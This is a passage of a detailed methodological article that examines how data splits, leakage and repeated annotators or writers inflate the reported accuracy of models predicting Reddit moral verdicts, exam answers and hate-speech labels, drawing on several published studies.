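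### Below the baseline, but better than guessing

An accuracy below the majority baseline might suggest that the models learnt nothing about new situations. But their macro F1 scores there are 53 to 56, and blind guessing can't exceed 50. With two labels, a model's accuracy and macro F1, together with the share of NTA verdicts, are enough to work out how often it answered YTA and how often it was right to do so. Plepi and colleagues don't report these figures, but the arithmetic gives approximately the following:

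| Model and split | Share of its answers that are YTA | Right when it answers YTA | Share of YTA verdicts it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, random | 29% | 78% | 75% |
| Averaged embeddings, new situations | 23% | 40% | 31% |
| Authorship attribution, new situations | 18% | 43% | 27% |
| Priming, new situations | 11% | 44% | 17% |

In the new situations, 29% of the verdicts are YTA. When the models answer YTA, they are right 40% to 44% of the time, so the titles of new posts are of some use in predicting the verdict. But NTA would still be right more often in those cases. Averaged embeddings answers YTA on just over a fifth of the test verdicts, which lowers its accuracy from the 71% it would get by always answering NTA to 66.5%. Priming has the highest accuracy on new situations largely because it answers YTA half as often.

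The training method may have encouraged this. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, called the loss. For a single verdict the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Plepi and colleagues instead used *focal loss*, because NTA verdicts far outnumber YTA ones. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for programs that find objects in images, whose training data is also very unbalanced. It multiplies the usual loss by an extra factor:

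loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × log *p*

If γ is 2, the loss on a verdict that the model predicts with *p* = 0.9 falls to a hundredth of its usual value, while the loss on one with *p* = 0.3 falls to about half. Training therefore concentrates on the verdicts that the model gets wrong, many of which will be YTA in this corpus.

Even so, focal loss alone shouldn't push a well-trained model below the baseline. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model which minimises focal loss perfectly still chooses the most probable label, whatever the value of γ, but the probabilities it outputs are wrong. By the paper's formula, if γ were 2, a model whose only information was that 71% of verdicts are NTA would give NTA a probability of about 58%. It would still predict NTA every time, but a smaller error could change its prediction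 to YTA.

Two other causes could have a larger effect. The first is extra weight on the rarer label, which people often add when they use focal loss. If the weights made NTA and YTA count equally overall, the best strategy would be to answer YTA whenever its probability exceeded about 29%, which lowers accuracy and usually raises macro F1. Plepi and colleagues report neither their value of γ nor any weights. The second possible cause is overfitting. After ten passes over the same titles, a model may become very confident in its answers for them and carry that confidence over to new titles that merely look similar.

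The comparison with the baseline is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline rule is ideal for accuracy and the models may have been trained to optimise something else. A stricter cut-off for answering YTA, chosen on the validation data, should bring their accuracy back up to about 71%. But Plepi and colleagues describe the same training for all three splits, so the training loss doesn't explain why accuracy is nearly 20 points higher on the random split.

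### Two clues in the scores

The author-ID model's score on new annotators suggests an explanation. The model receives a title and an ID token, but on the annotator-disjoint split the test annotators' tokens never occurred in training, so it can't have learnt anything from them. Plepi, Welch and Flek list the method's inability to generalise to unseen people as a drawback. Yet the model scores 84.3% on such people, 14 points above the baseline and within a point of its score on the random split. Since the ID can't be the source of that accuracy, it must come from the title.

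A title could help because the model can process the situation it describes, or because the same title appeared in training. The situation-disjoint split separates these explanations by testing the model on IDs that appeared in training with titles that didn't. The model scores 66.7% on this split, so most of the title's contribution on the other two splits probably comes from its having appeared in training. This is an inference from the published scores, but it is hard to avoid because the model's only inputs are the ID and the title.

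Recognising a post is especially useful here because the people who gave the training verdicts had read the whole post. A model trained on several verdicts about the cat's removal has indirectly learnt how people react to the shock collar, even though the title doesn't mention it. A test post has about seven training verdicts on average under both the random and the annotator-disjoint split, so a lookup predictor would also score about the same on both.

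A direct test of this would use a model that receives the title but no information about the annotator. Plepi and colleagues report no such model for this task. The closest is the author-ID model tested on new annotators, because their ID tokens are uninformative.

When tested on new annotators, the priming model almost certainly answered NTA for every or nearly every verdict. Its accuracy falls to 70.2%, and its macro F1 is 41.2, exactly what always answering NTA would give. Plepi and colleagues instead conclude that priming suffers greatly from not having the same people to train on.

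The priming model seems to have stopped using its input altogether, which happens when a training run fails. A model that had relied too much on familiar people would more likely make varied mistakes about new ones. The author-ID model also scores 84.3% on this split using the same titles that the priming model receives. A version of the priming model that also reads the annotator's comment scores 89.7% on new annotators, so sampled comments don't prevent a model from handling new people. Retraining the failed model from a different random starting point would show whether the collapse was an accident. Until someone does that, the 13.7-point fall is weak evidence that repeated annotators matter.

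### When the model can read the comment

Plepi and colleagues also tested interpretation models on the same three splits. These models also receive the annotator's comment, with the verdict words removed. "Text only" means the model gets the title and the comment but nothing about the annotator. The table also includes the team's test of Botzer and colleagues' classifier.

| Interpretation model | Random | Annotator-disjoint | Situation-disjoint |
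|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 91.7 / 90.0 | 91.2 / 89.5 | 83.0 / 79.0 |
| Botzer and colleagues' classifier | 89.2 / 87.0 | 84.6 / 82.2 | 78.4 / 71.6 |
| Averaged embeddings | 91.7 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 90.0 | 83.4 / 79.5 |
| Priming | 90.9 / 89.0 | 89.7 / 87.4 | 80.6 / 75.7 |
| Authorship attribution | 91.9 / 90.1 | 68.8 / 64.3 | 84.2 / 79.7 |
| Graph attention network | 91.5 / 89.8 | 91.4 / 89.7 | 83.3 / 78.7 |
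| Author ID | 91.5 / 89.7 | 91.2 / 89.4 | 84.1 / 79.5 |

The order of the splits is the same for the text-only model, but it loses only 8.7 points on new situations, compared with 19.6 for the annotator model with averaged embeddings. A comment usually shows which side its writer takes, in phrases that people use about many kinds of conflict. A model that has learnt those phrases can use them to classify comments on a new post, where remembered verdicts don't help.

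Leakage still matters for this task. On new situations, the text-only model's error rate doubles from 8.3% to 17.0%, and the annotator model's rises by a factor of 2.4, from 13.9% to 33.5%. When a comment is ambiguous, a model can still often guess the verdict from how others judged the same post in the training data. It can identify the post from its title or from details in the comment.

The random split also hides the effect of personalisation, which Plepi and colleagues wanted to measure. On that split, the best personalised model beats the text-only one by 0.2 points, which isn't statistically significant. On new situations it leads by 1.2 points (p < 0.0003). So information about the annotator seems to help a model interpret a comment, but the benefit shows only when the model can't use other people's verdicts on the same post.

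Authorship attribution is surprisingly inaccurate on new annotators, at 68.8%, 22 points below the text-only model. Its macro F1 of 64.3 shows that, unlike priming in the other task, it didn't collapse into always answering NTA. The same arithmetic as before suggests that it answered YTA on about a third of the test verdicts and that roughly half of those answers were wrong, even though the text-only model classifies the same comments correctly nine times out of ten. The information about the annotator evidently made its predictions worse.

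That could happen because the authorship network learnt only to tell training annotators apart, so it may give new annotators embeddings unlike any the interpretation model was trained on. But the annotator model uses the same method and scores 85.2% on new annotators. A weakness in the method should have harmed both models, unless the interpretation model relied more heavily on the embeddings. This result too could come from a single bad training run.

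### Closer relationships and familiar annotators

Plepi and colleagues looked more closely at the situation-disjoint results, which they considered the clearest demonstration of performance. They first divided the posts by how close the people in conflict were, using groups from Welch and colleagues, who had linked posts with similar SBERT embeddings and run an algorithm that finds tightly linked groups. On inspection, the three main groups seemed to differ in the poster's relationship to the others: family, close relationships such as friends, and distant ones such as colleagues or strangers.

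| Annotator model (macro F1, new situations) | Family | Close | Distant | Family minus distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 66.3 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 7.7 |
| Averaged embeddings | 65.7 | 62.1 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| Priming | 67.9 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 6.3 |
| Author ID | 64.5 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 5.6 |
| Authorship attribution | 64.5 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 4.8 |

Every model does best on family conflicts and worst on those in distant relationships. Plepi and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps more when the relationship is closer, but they don't show that the pattern is absent or weaker in a model without personalisation for this task. Welch and colleagues had found the same order in a model that read only titles and comments, with macro F1 of 79.0 for family, 76.7 for close and 75.9 for distant relationships, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict. The gap between family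 and distant relationships is larger in the annotator models, at 5 to 8 points rather than 3, but the tasks are too different to tell whether personalisation is the reason.

The groups are rough. Two members of Welch's team sorted 100 posts by hand and agreed only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.33, where 1 means identical grouping and 0 is the level expected by chance. Computer grouping based on the posts' full text scored 0.38 against one person's groups and 0.15 against the other's.

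All five models score higher in every group than on the whole situation-disjoint split. Priming, for example, scores at least 61.6 in each group but 52.9 overall. If the groups together make up the test set, the overall F1 for each label must lie between the lowest and highest group scores for that label, so an overall macro F1 nearly nine points below the lowest group score is very unlikely. Plepi and colleagues probably averaged the group scores differently, perhaps over posts, as Welch and colleagues did. The group scores can be compared with one another, but not with the main table or the 50% baseline they quote beside them.

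They also tested whether the models predict annotators better when the training data includes more of their verdicts. They grouped annotators by number of training verdicts, up to 463, and correlated that number with each group's average accuracy. The correlation was between 0.19 and 0.22, depending on the model, so the number of verdicts is associated with only 4% to 5% of the variation in average accuracy (the correlation squared). The correlation was strongest for family conflicts (0.18 to 0.25) and indistinguishable from zero for close relationships. If knowing a person's past verdicts helped greatly with new situations, accuracy should rise more steeply with the number of verdicts.

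Among the 715 annotators with at least ten test verdicts, Plepi and colleagues found that the models' accuracy differed widely between individuals. Some of that spread is chance, because an accuracy of about 67% measured on ten verdicts has a standard error of 15 points. Some of it also reflects how lenient people are, since a model that mostly answers NTA will be accurate for anyone who mostly does the same. But where annotators' gender and age were known, each model's accuracy differed by less than two points between men and women and between younger and older annotators.

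### Experience or leakage

Plepi and colleagues take the main result to suggest that "having experience with interpreting specific situations is more helpful" than having experience with specific people. In the annotator task, the model's experience of a situation is other people's verdicts on it, so their explanation and the leakage explanation describe the same mechanism. Which accuracy figure applies depends on whether the model would have those verdicts in practice. It would have them when predicting the next comment in a busy thread, so 86% is a fair estimate for that use. If the task is to judge a conflict that nobody has discussed, the relevant figure is 66% to 70%, which is no better than always answering NTA.

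The loss of those verdicts may not explain the whole fall. The test posts might be harder, but Plepi and colleagues' baselines differ by only one point between the splits, and a random draw of some 2,000 posts is unlikely to be much harder than the rest. The training data also differs. With a 70% training share, a random split leaves nearly all 21,000 posts with at least one training verdict, while a situation-disjoint split trains on only about 14,700 posts, with more verdicts on each. The model therefore has 30% fewer titles from which to learn what makes people side with a poster. That could lower accuracy a little even without any leakage, though hardly by 20 points. To separate the effects, researchers could keep the test verdicts fixed and train two models on equal amounts of data from equally many posts, giving only one of them other verdicts on the test posts.

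The experiment also has no test in which both the annotators and the situations are new, because Plepi and colleagues did not want to discard data. Every score on new situations therefore comes mostly from annotators who also appear in the training data. The author-ID result suggests that replacing them with new annotators would change little, since known IDs bring no visible benefit on new situations. But in the drug experiments described earlier, the loss when both members of a pair were new exceeded the sum of the separate losses, so the scores for new annotators and new situations can't simply be combined to predict the score when both are new.

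The annotators' profiles may also leak test data. A model can use a person's comments on any post except the one being judged, including other posts in the test data. If Plepi and colleagues computed one fixed profile from all of a person's comments, it would also contain the comment whose verdict the model has to predict, diluted among the others. The graph covers all 13,000 annotators and probably includes links that exist only because two people commented on the same test post. The published code should show which comments and links went into each split. Any such leak would most likely have raised the scores on new situations, so the true drop would be larger than the measured one.

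Testing on new annotators may also have had little effect because these models learn little about any annotator. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), a later study of Reddit verdicts, found that a few of an annotator's comments, chosen for their similarity, predicted verdicts better than many or all of that person's posts. An average over everything someone has written, or over a random sample of it, may obscure the views that matter for a particular conflict. With better profiles, a model could gain more from knowing the annotator, and testing it on new annotators might then lower its score by more than the tenth of a point lost with averaged embeddings in 2022.

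## Repeat experiments: whether the gap persists and whether the best method changes

Two later papers ran the same three splits on the Reddit verdicts, one with models that write comments and the other with models that receive selected information about each annotator. In both, accuracy on new situations is 12 to 19 points lower than on a random split. The repeats also show that a random split can mislead researchers about which method is best, because it mostly compares how well the methods memorise the training data.

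### The gap with other models

In 2024, Plepi, Welch and Flek tried to make a model write the comment a particular person would write about a conflict. Their best design is a *twin encoder*. One part of the network reads the post's title, another reads *self-disclosures* (sentences in which the person mentions something about themselves, such as having children or an ex), and the network combines the two to write a comment. They built one version on BART and one on FlanT5. The versions of these language models they used had at most 320 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have.

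The generated comments include a verdict, so they also serve as predictions. For a post about refusing to cover shifts for coworkers with period pain, the FlanT5 version generated a comment that began with NTA, and the BART version, imitating the same person, generated one that began with YTA. Plepi, Welch and Flek extracted these tags and compared them with the person's real verdicts.

In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, first posted in December 2025, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues returned to the type of classifier used in 2022 to find out what kind of personal information helps most. They used search patterns to find four types of self-disclosure in annotators' comments, and a clustering algorithm to group comments into ten more categories, such as parenting or food. For each of the 14 categories, they trained a separate annotator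 model, which received up to five of the annotator's comments from that category, chosen for similarity to the post. They averaged results over five training runs.

Each cell gives accuracy, then macro F1, in percent. The last row is the average of the 14 categories.

| Model | Random | Annotator-disjoint | Situation-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, 2022 | 86.1 / 83.3 | 86.0 / 83.2 | 66.5 / 56.2 |
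| BART twin encoder, 2024 | 83.4 / 79.2 | 74.0 / 62.2 | 68.1 / 51.2 |
| FlanT5 twin encoder, 2024 | 77.1 / 73.5 | 76.2 / 72.8 | 65.5 / 56.8 |
| One category of comments, 2025 | 85.8 / 83.1 | 85.4 / 82.6 | 66.8 / 56.7 |

On new situations, every row is again below the 71% that always answering NTA would score. Plepi, Welch and Flek trained the twin encoders to reproduce whole comments rather than choose between two labels, and used the validation data to stop training early. Both versions still score below 71%, so the focal loss and the ten full training passes of the 2022 experiment can't be the only reasons annotator models fall below that baseline.

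The FlanT5 version scored less than a point lower on new annotators, and the 2025 models scored 0.4 points lower on average. Only BART dropped sharply, losing 9.4 points of accuracy and 17 of macro F1. If every generated comment contains a verdict and about 70% of the real verdicts are NTA, these scores imply that BART answered YTA about 25% of the time on the random split but only about 14% of the time on new annotators. It was therefore closer to always answering NTA, as the priming model did in 2022.

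BART was also less stable than FlanT5. When Plepi, Welch and Flek gave BART-based models randomly chosen self-disclosures or comments, the output shrank to just NTA and YTA tags. Since FlanT5 has the same design and receives the same kind of personal information, BART's drop in score probably has more to do with how BART trained than with how much repeated annotators help in general. The paper gives one score per model and split, so readers can't tell whether a second training run would have shown the same drop.

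### Differences that disappear when situations repeat

The 14 categories in the 2025 paper give an unusually clear view of what a random split hides. The models are the same except for the comments they receive, and Henderson and colleagues tested all of them on all three splits:

| Split | Lowest and highest accuracy | Lowest and highest macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 to 85.9 | 83.0 to 83.3 |
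| Annotator-disjoint | 85.3 to 85.6 | 82.5 to 82.7 |
| Situation-disjoint | 64.8 to 67.8 | 55.8 to 58.6 |

On the two splits that repeat situations, all 14 models are within 0.3 points of each other. On new situations, they differ by up to about three points. A researcher who ran only the random split would have concluded that giving a model information about the annotator makes no difference.

The amount of information the model has about annotators also seems to make little difference. About 69% of annotators had written at least five comments that matched the demographics patterns, while only 23% had written that many in the food and meals group. The models using these two groups of comments score 85.8% and 85.7% respectively on the random split, and 67.4% and 65.6% on new situations.

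An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has seen a title in training and gives NTA a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The annotator's comments suggest a strict person, so the model cuts the odds by 40%, to 5.4 to 1. The probability is now 84%, and the model still predicts NTA. If the title is new, the model may start at only 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The same cut lowers the odds to 0.9 to 1, or 47%, and the prediction changes to YTA. The information about the annotator is equally strong in both cases, but it affects accuracy only when other people's verdicts haven't already made the model confident.

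The three-point spread on new situations isn't all real difference between kinds of information, though. Henderson and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, and a model that has to generalise from unfamiliar titles may well vary more from run to run. They compared 17 variants with a baseline at the 5% significance level, at which about one would pass by chance. The two measures also disagree about the order of the four types of self-disclosure:

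| Type of self-disclosure | Accuracy, new situations | Macro F1, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| Experiences | 66.7 | 56.1 |
| Relationships | 67.8 | 56.0 |

Henderson and colleagues rank the types by macro F1, which puts demographics first and relationships last, as they had predicted. Relationships come first by accuracy, probably because some of the models are simply more likely to answer YTA than others. The categories also contain errors. In a hand check of 100 comments of each type, 9 to 25 per type were not clean self-disclosures.

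### Five well-chosen comments

A larger and more convincing difference appears when the model can draw on all of a person's comments, whatever their category. Henderson and colleagues compared the comments most similar to the post with comments chosen at random, using the situation-disjoint split:

| Maximum comments per annotator | Most similar to the post | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.4 / 62.6 | 67.1 / 58.1 |
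| 10 | 69.7 / 60.1 | 67.7 / 58.7 |
| 15 | 70.5 / 60.9 | 68.6 / 57.5 |
| 20 | 69.2 / 60.0 | 68.6 / 59.1 |
| 25 | 67.9 / 58.5 | 67.3 / 58.4 |
| 30 | 68.8 / 59.2 | 68.3 / 58.7 |

Choosing similar comments adds 4.3 points of accuracy and 4.5 of macro F1 when five comments are used (p < 0.0002), but less than a point on both measures when 20 or more are used. Henderson and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to each further comment being less relevant than the last.

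The model's accuracy of 71.4% is only just above that of always predicting NTA, but no other annotator model in the three papers reaches that baseline on new situations. By the arithmetic used earlier for the 2022 models, it predicts YTA for about 22% of the test verdicts. About half of those predictions are correct, and they cover about 39% of the real YTA verdicts. For the 2022 model with averaged embeddings, only 40% of the YTA predictions were correct, and they covered 31% of the real YTA verdicts.

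One likely reason is that a similar comment often contains the person's verdict on a similar conflict. Many of the example comments in the paper still begin with their tags. A model could use such verdicts legitimately, because it would also have them when predicting how a regular commenter will judge a new post.

Selecting comments by category excludes most of the five most similar ones. About 75% of these match none of the four types of self-disclosure, and 78% belong to none of the ten clusters. This helps explain why every category model scores lower than the model that selects from all comments.

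The team didn't publish this comparison for the random split. The other differences between their models nearly vanish on that split, so the paper's most useful finding, a gain of four points, might have shrunk to a few tenths of a point and looked like noise.

### The best method depends on the split

Repeated situations can make methods look alike, but they can also make one look much better than another when the two are about equally good on new situations. On the random split, averaged embeddings lead the FlanT5 twin encoder by 9 points of accuracy and 9.8 points of macro F1. On new situations, they lead by 1 point of accuracy and trail by 0.6 points of macro F1.

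The order of the three models changes with both the split and the measure:

| Split | Order by accuracy | Order by macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Averaged embeddings, BART, FlanT5 | Averaged embeddings, BART, FlanT5 |
| Annotator-disjoint | Averaged embeddings, FlanT5, BART | Averaged embeddings, FlanT5, BART |
| Situation-disjoint | BART, averaged embeddings, FlanT5 | FlanT5, averaged embeddings, BART |

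FlanT5 goes from last to first on macro F1, and BART falls from second place to last. FlanT5's 0.6-point lead over averaged embeddings on new situations is too small to show that it is better, but the disappearance of a lead of more than nine points is much harder to attribute to chance. In the 2022 results, priming similarly went from the lowest accuracy of the five annotator models on the random split to the highest on new situations.

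Both effects are consistent with a random split that mainly measures memorisation. The 14 category models are the same classifier with slightly different inputs, so they memorise the training posts equally well and get the same score. A model that must write a whole comment and stops training early may memorise fewer verdicts. It would then score lower on a random split, even if it predicts verdicts on new posts just as well.

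Plepi, Welch and Flek used the random split by default in their 2024 paper. They say in their introduction that the generator outperforms earlier models at predicting verdicts, but their results support this only in part, and only on the situation-disjoint split. BART, at 68.1%, beats averaged embeddings on accuracy but not priming, which had reached 69.6%.

They also chose their designs and settings on the random split, then tested only the two best models on the other splits. They compared designs using BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs a generated comment shares with the real one. The FlanT5 twin encoder scored 9.0 out of 100. Versions of Llama 2, a family of larger language models, scored at most 6.5 when given examples of the person's writing in a prompt. The team concluded that purpose-built designs beat large language models.

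The random split gave the twin encoder some advantage over the prompted Llama models, because it had usually trained on other people's comments about the same post, while they had not trained on the data at all. This can't explain the whole lead, because the smallest Llama 2 model also scored only 6.5 after the team trained it on the same task. A comparison on new situations would show how much of the lead remains.

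The same problem affects the human evaluation. Raters read 20 of a person's self-disclosures and then ranked three comments on one post by how likely that person was to have written them. The comments were by the person, somebody else and the FlanT5 model. Raters put the model's comment above the other person's 67% of the time, close to the 71% for the person's own comment. If these 100 examples came from the default split, the model had probably trained on other comments about most of the posts, perhaps including the other person's comment in the ranking. The result doesn't show that the model can predict how someone would react to a new conflict.

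The papers also seem to disagree about how much personal information to use, though their results may not conflict. Plepi, Welch and Flek got their best BLEU-2 score with 20 self-disclosures, while Henderson and colleagues did best with five comments, which they describe as contrary to previous work. They suggest that imitating someone's style takes more examples than predicting a verdict. Another possible reason is the split, since the 2024 result comes from a random split and the 2025 result from new situations. The units also differ. When Henderson and colleagues used similar sentences, which are closer to what the 2024 model received, accuracy rose slightly from 67.4% with five to 68.6% with 30.

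### Two discrepancies in the 2025 paper

The text of the 2025 paper says that a model with no comments from the annotator performs worst and that using all comments works better. The table of results shows the opposite:

| Information about the annotator | Accuracy, new situations | Macro F1, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All comments | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Five most similar comments | 71.4 | 62.6 |

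Someone may have swapped the first two rows, but a swap wouldn't fully explain why the text and table disagree. The model without comments would still not be the worst, because the model that uses comments about relationship issues with men has an accuracy of 64.8% and a macro F1 of 55.8. As printed, 8 of the 14 category models also have lower accuracy than the model given no information about the annotator, though 11 have higher macro F1.

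The discrepancy matters because the 2022 paper had no annotator model that worked without information about the annotator. The two rows differ by only about a point, whichever way round they belong, so an average of everything a person has written seems to add little or nothing on new situations. This supports the suspicion that annotator models lose so little accuracy on new annotators partly because they learn little about the annotators they were trained on. The published results don't include the no-comments model on the random split. A score of about 85% there would be the most direct evidence yet that the titles alone produce the high scores.

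The paper's versions also differ on diverse sampling, which draws an annotator's comments from several categories. The first version's abstract says a more diverse sample performs best, while the second version's discussion says diverse sampling is better than using all comments but not better than choosing similar ones from the full pool. The results support the second version, since the three diverse models score 66.3% to 68.1% in accuracy and 55.6 to 56.7 in macro F1, well below the model with five similar comments.

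### How independent the repeats are

The three papers are not independent confirmations. They all use verdicts on the same collection of about 21,000 posts. Charles Welch co-wrote all three, and Joan Plepi and Lucie Flek co-wrote the 2022 and 2024 papers. Plepi, Welch and Flek reused the 2022 splits, and Henderson and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2022 situation-disjoint results with the same title encoder and training settings. The test posts were therefore probably the same each time, so if the original draw included unusually difficult posts, the later experiments would have included them too.

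The 2024 scores may not cover the same verdicts as the 2022 scores beside them. The 2024 dataset includes only people with between 20 and 500 self-disclosures, which leaves 95,000 verdicts by 6,000 people. Henderson and colleagues attribute a dataset of 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 people to the 2024 paper, but those figures match the 2022 corpus. If the twin encoders were tested on the smaller set, part of their difference from averaged embeddings could come from the data.

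Still, the repeats show that the low score was not an accident of one training run. Henderson and colleagues' model with all comments follows the 2022 approach and scores 65.9% and 55.9 on new situations, close to the original 66.5% and 56.2. The gap also appears with the twin encoders, which are a different kind of network trained on a different task.

In the 2022 experiment, test comments may have leaked into annotators' profiles. The 2025 data also helps show whether this affected the results. Henderson and colleagues describe a separate pool of 3.6 million comments by the same annotators, which excludes comments on the 21,000 posts. With profiles built from this pool, accuracy is still 19 points lower on the situation-disjoint split than on the random split, so leaked comments are unlikely to explain the high scores on the random split.

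None of this shows how large the gap would be with current large language models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three splits on the Reddit data with such a model, and it's unclear whether anyone has tried the same comparison on another corpus. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests how stable models' verdicts are by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judge posts from the forum and then altered versions of them. The study doesn't train the models on the forum's verdicts or have them predict those of particular annotators, so it has no training and test verdicts to split. The choice of split would matter again if researchers fine-tuned one of these models on the verdicts, or put other people's verdicts on the same post into its prompt.

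## Experiments that hold out people: when a repeated annotator or writer is the larger problem

On the Reddit corpus, testing on new annotators barely changed most scores. On some other datasets, accuracy falls by ten or twenty points when the people in the test data are absent from the training data. The largest drops mostly involve people who wrote the text the model reads, whereas Reddit annotators judge text written by someone else.

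### Writers and labellers

A *writer* produces the text that a model classifies, such as an exam question or a tweet. A *labeller*, like the annotators in earlier sections, only labels text.

Writers' habits show up in the text a model reads, so the model can learn them without being given the writers' IDs. Suppose a worker who writes multiple-choice questions tends to make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones. A model that learns to pick the longest answer will do well on that worker's other questions without understanding them. If the worker appears only in the test data, the model can't have learnt the habit from that worker's questions.

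A labeller's habits show up only in the labels. In the toy grid from the first section, Ben is harsher than Ana, but both judge the same post about household chores, so a model that reads only the post has no information about whose verdict it is predicting. Repeated labellers can therefore help a model only if it receives a labeller ID or profile, or if the text reveals who labelled it, for example because one person judges all the posts about weddings.

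The same person can be both an annotator and a writer. Someone who comments on a forum post is an annotator for an annotator model and a writer for an interpretation model.

### Crowd workers who write exam questions

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran the experiments that made this problem widely known. Their "annotators" are writers in the sense used here. They chose three datasets for which they could find out who had written each example:

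- OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, each based on a fact that the worker received.
- CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.
- MNLI pairs a given sentence with a second one, which a worker wrote to follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The model has to tell which.

Training BERT with the writer's ID in front of the text raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the gains on OpenBookQA (p = 0.02) and MNLI (p < 0.000001) probably aren't.

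A small gain from adding the writer's ID doesn't prove that writers matter little, because the model may already be able to identify them from their text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writer of an example, choosing among the five most prolific workers and "other". On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for those five were between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for each of the top five on MNLI.

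They then held out writers in two ways. In one set of tests, the test data was all the examples by a single prolific worker. In the other, it came from a group of five workers who had each written little. The table shows accuracy in these tests minus accuracy on a random split of the same size, in percentage points.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
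| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| One prolific writer held out | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Five minor writers held out | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy falls consistently only for the minor writers of OpenBookQA. Each group of them wrote between about 44 and 131 questions. An accuracy near 50% measured on 44 questions has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the figure of 23.3 is imprecise. But accuracy fell for all five groups, by an average of 17 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

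A fall in accuracy could also mean that the new writers' questions are harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just harder, training on a few examples from the same writer should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific writers.

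This control also shows that a comparison with a random split can wrongly suggest that repeated writers don't matter. When the training data included nothing by the two most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, BERT scored 4.2 and 7.7 points higher on their questions than on random ones. Its accuracy rose further once it had trained on some of the same writers' work, so their questions were probably easy and the model also gained from learning their habits.

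Geva and colleagues ran this control only for prolific writers, so it doesn't establish how much of the 17-point fall for minor writers comes from harder questions. It also may not separate a writer's style from subject matter. If a worker wrote several OpenBookQA questions from the same or related facts, moving some of them into training would also give the model content that helps it answer the rest.

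On MNLI the extra examples changed little. Geva and colleagues suggest that its size (400,000 examples by 380 people) and more even workloads make the model less sensitive to any one writer. This fits their finding that BERT could hardly tell MNLI's writers apart. Writer identity still had some effect, since the ID added 1.6 points.

### Two users behind most of the hate speech

The most extreme case is one of the most popular datasets in hate speech detection, a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 with the labels "sexist", "racist" and "non-hate". In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) checked who had written the 14,949 tweets they could still download. Eight users had written all the racist tweets, and one of them had written 96%. Another user had written 44% of the sexist tweets. Together, these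 two users had written about 65% of the hateful tweets.

Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that recognised only these two users, and labelled everyone else's tweets non-hate, would reach an F1 of 87%. The shares they give imply a macro F1 nearer 84%, which is still higher than any model they tested scored on this dataset after they corrected two programming errors.

Both errors leaked test data into training. Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% for a model whose word embeddings they had trained on the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar reported 94% after making three copies of every hateful tweet to balance the classes before splitting the data at random. Arango and colleagues point out that with 15% of the data in the test set, a hateful tweet has a 38% chance of having copies on both sides. A rule that recognises the copies would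 find nearly every hateful test tweet, not 38% of them as they conclude, because once a copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.15², or 98%.

Arango and colleagues reran both methods without these errors, and then again with no user in both the training and the test data:

| Macro F1 | With the original error | Error corrected | Corrected, and users new |
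|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues' method | 93.1 | 73.1 | 43.9 |
| Agrawal and Awekar's method | 94.5 | 79.6 | 34.9 |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because it merges "sexist" and "racist" into one hateful class and averages over three test sets in which 33% to 66% of the tweets are hateful. A classifier that always answered "not hateful" would score about 32 on those sets, and Agrawal and Awekar's method did hardly better.

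Recall gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the balance of the test set. The corrected methods found 48% and 77% of the sexist tweets when the users were familiar, but 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets when the users were new. Most of those hateful tweets were also sexist, because Arango and colleagues always kept the main writer of racist tweets in the training data.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In one of the three test sets, nearly all the hateful tweets came from the user who had written 44% of the sexist ones. That set mainly measures how well the models handle one person's tweets, and removing that person also removed a large part of the sexist examples the models could learn from.

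Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. The two methods then scored 78.4 and 75.8 on new users. A new leak may have inflated these scores, because about half of the hateful tweets now came from the second collection, while all the other tweets came from the first. A model could therefore score higher by recognising which collection a tweet came from.

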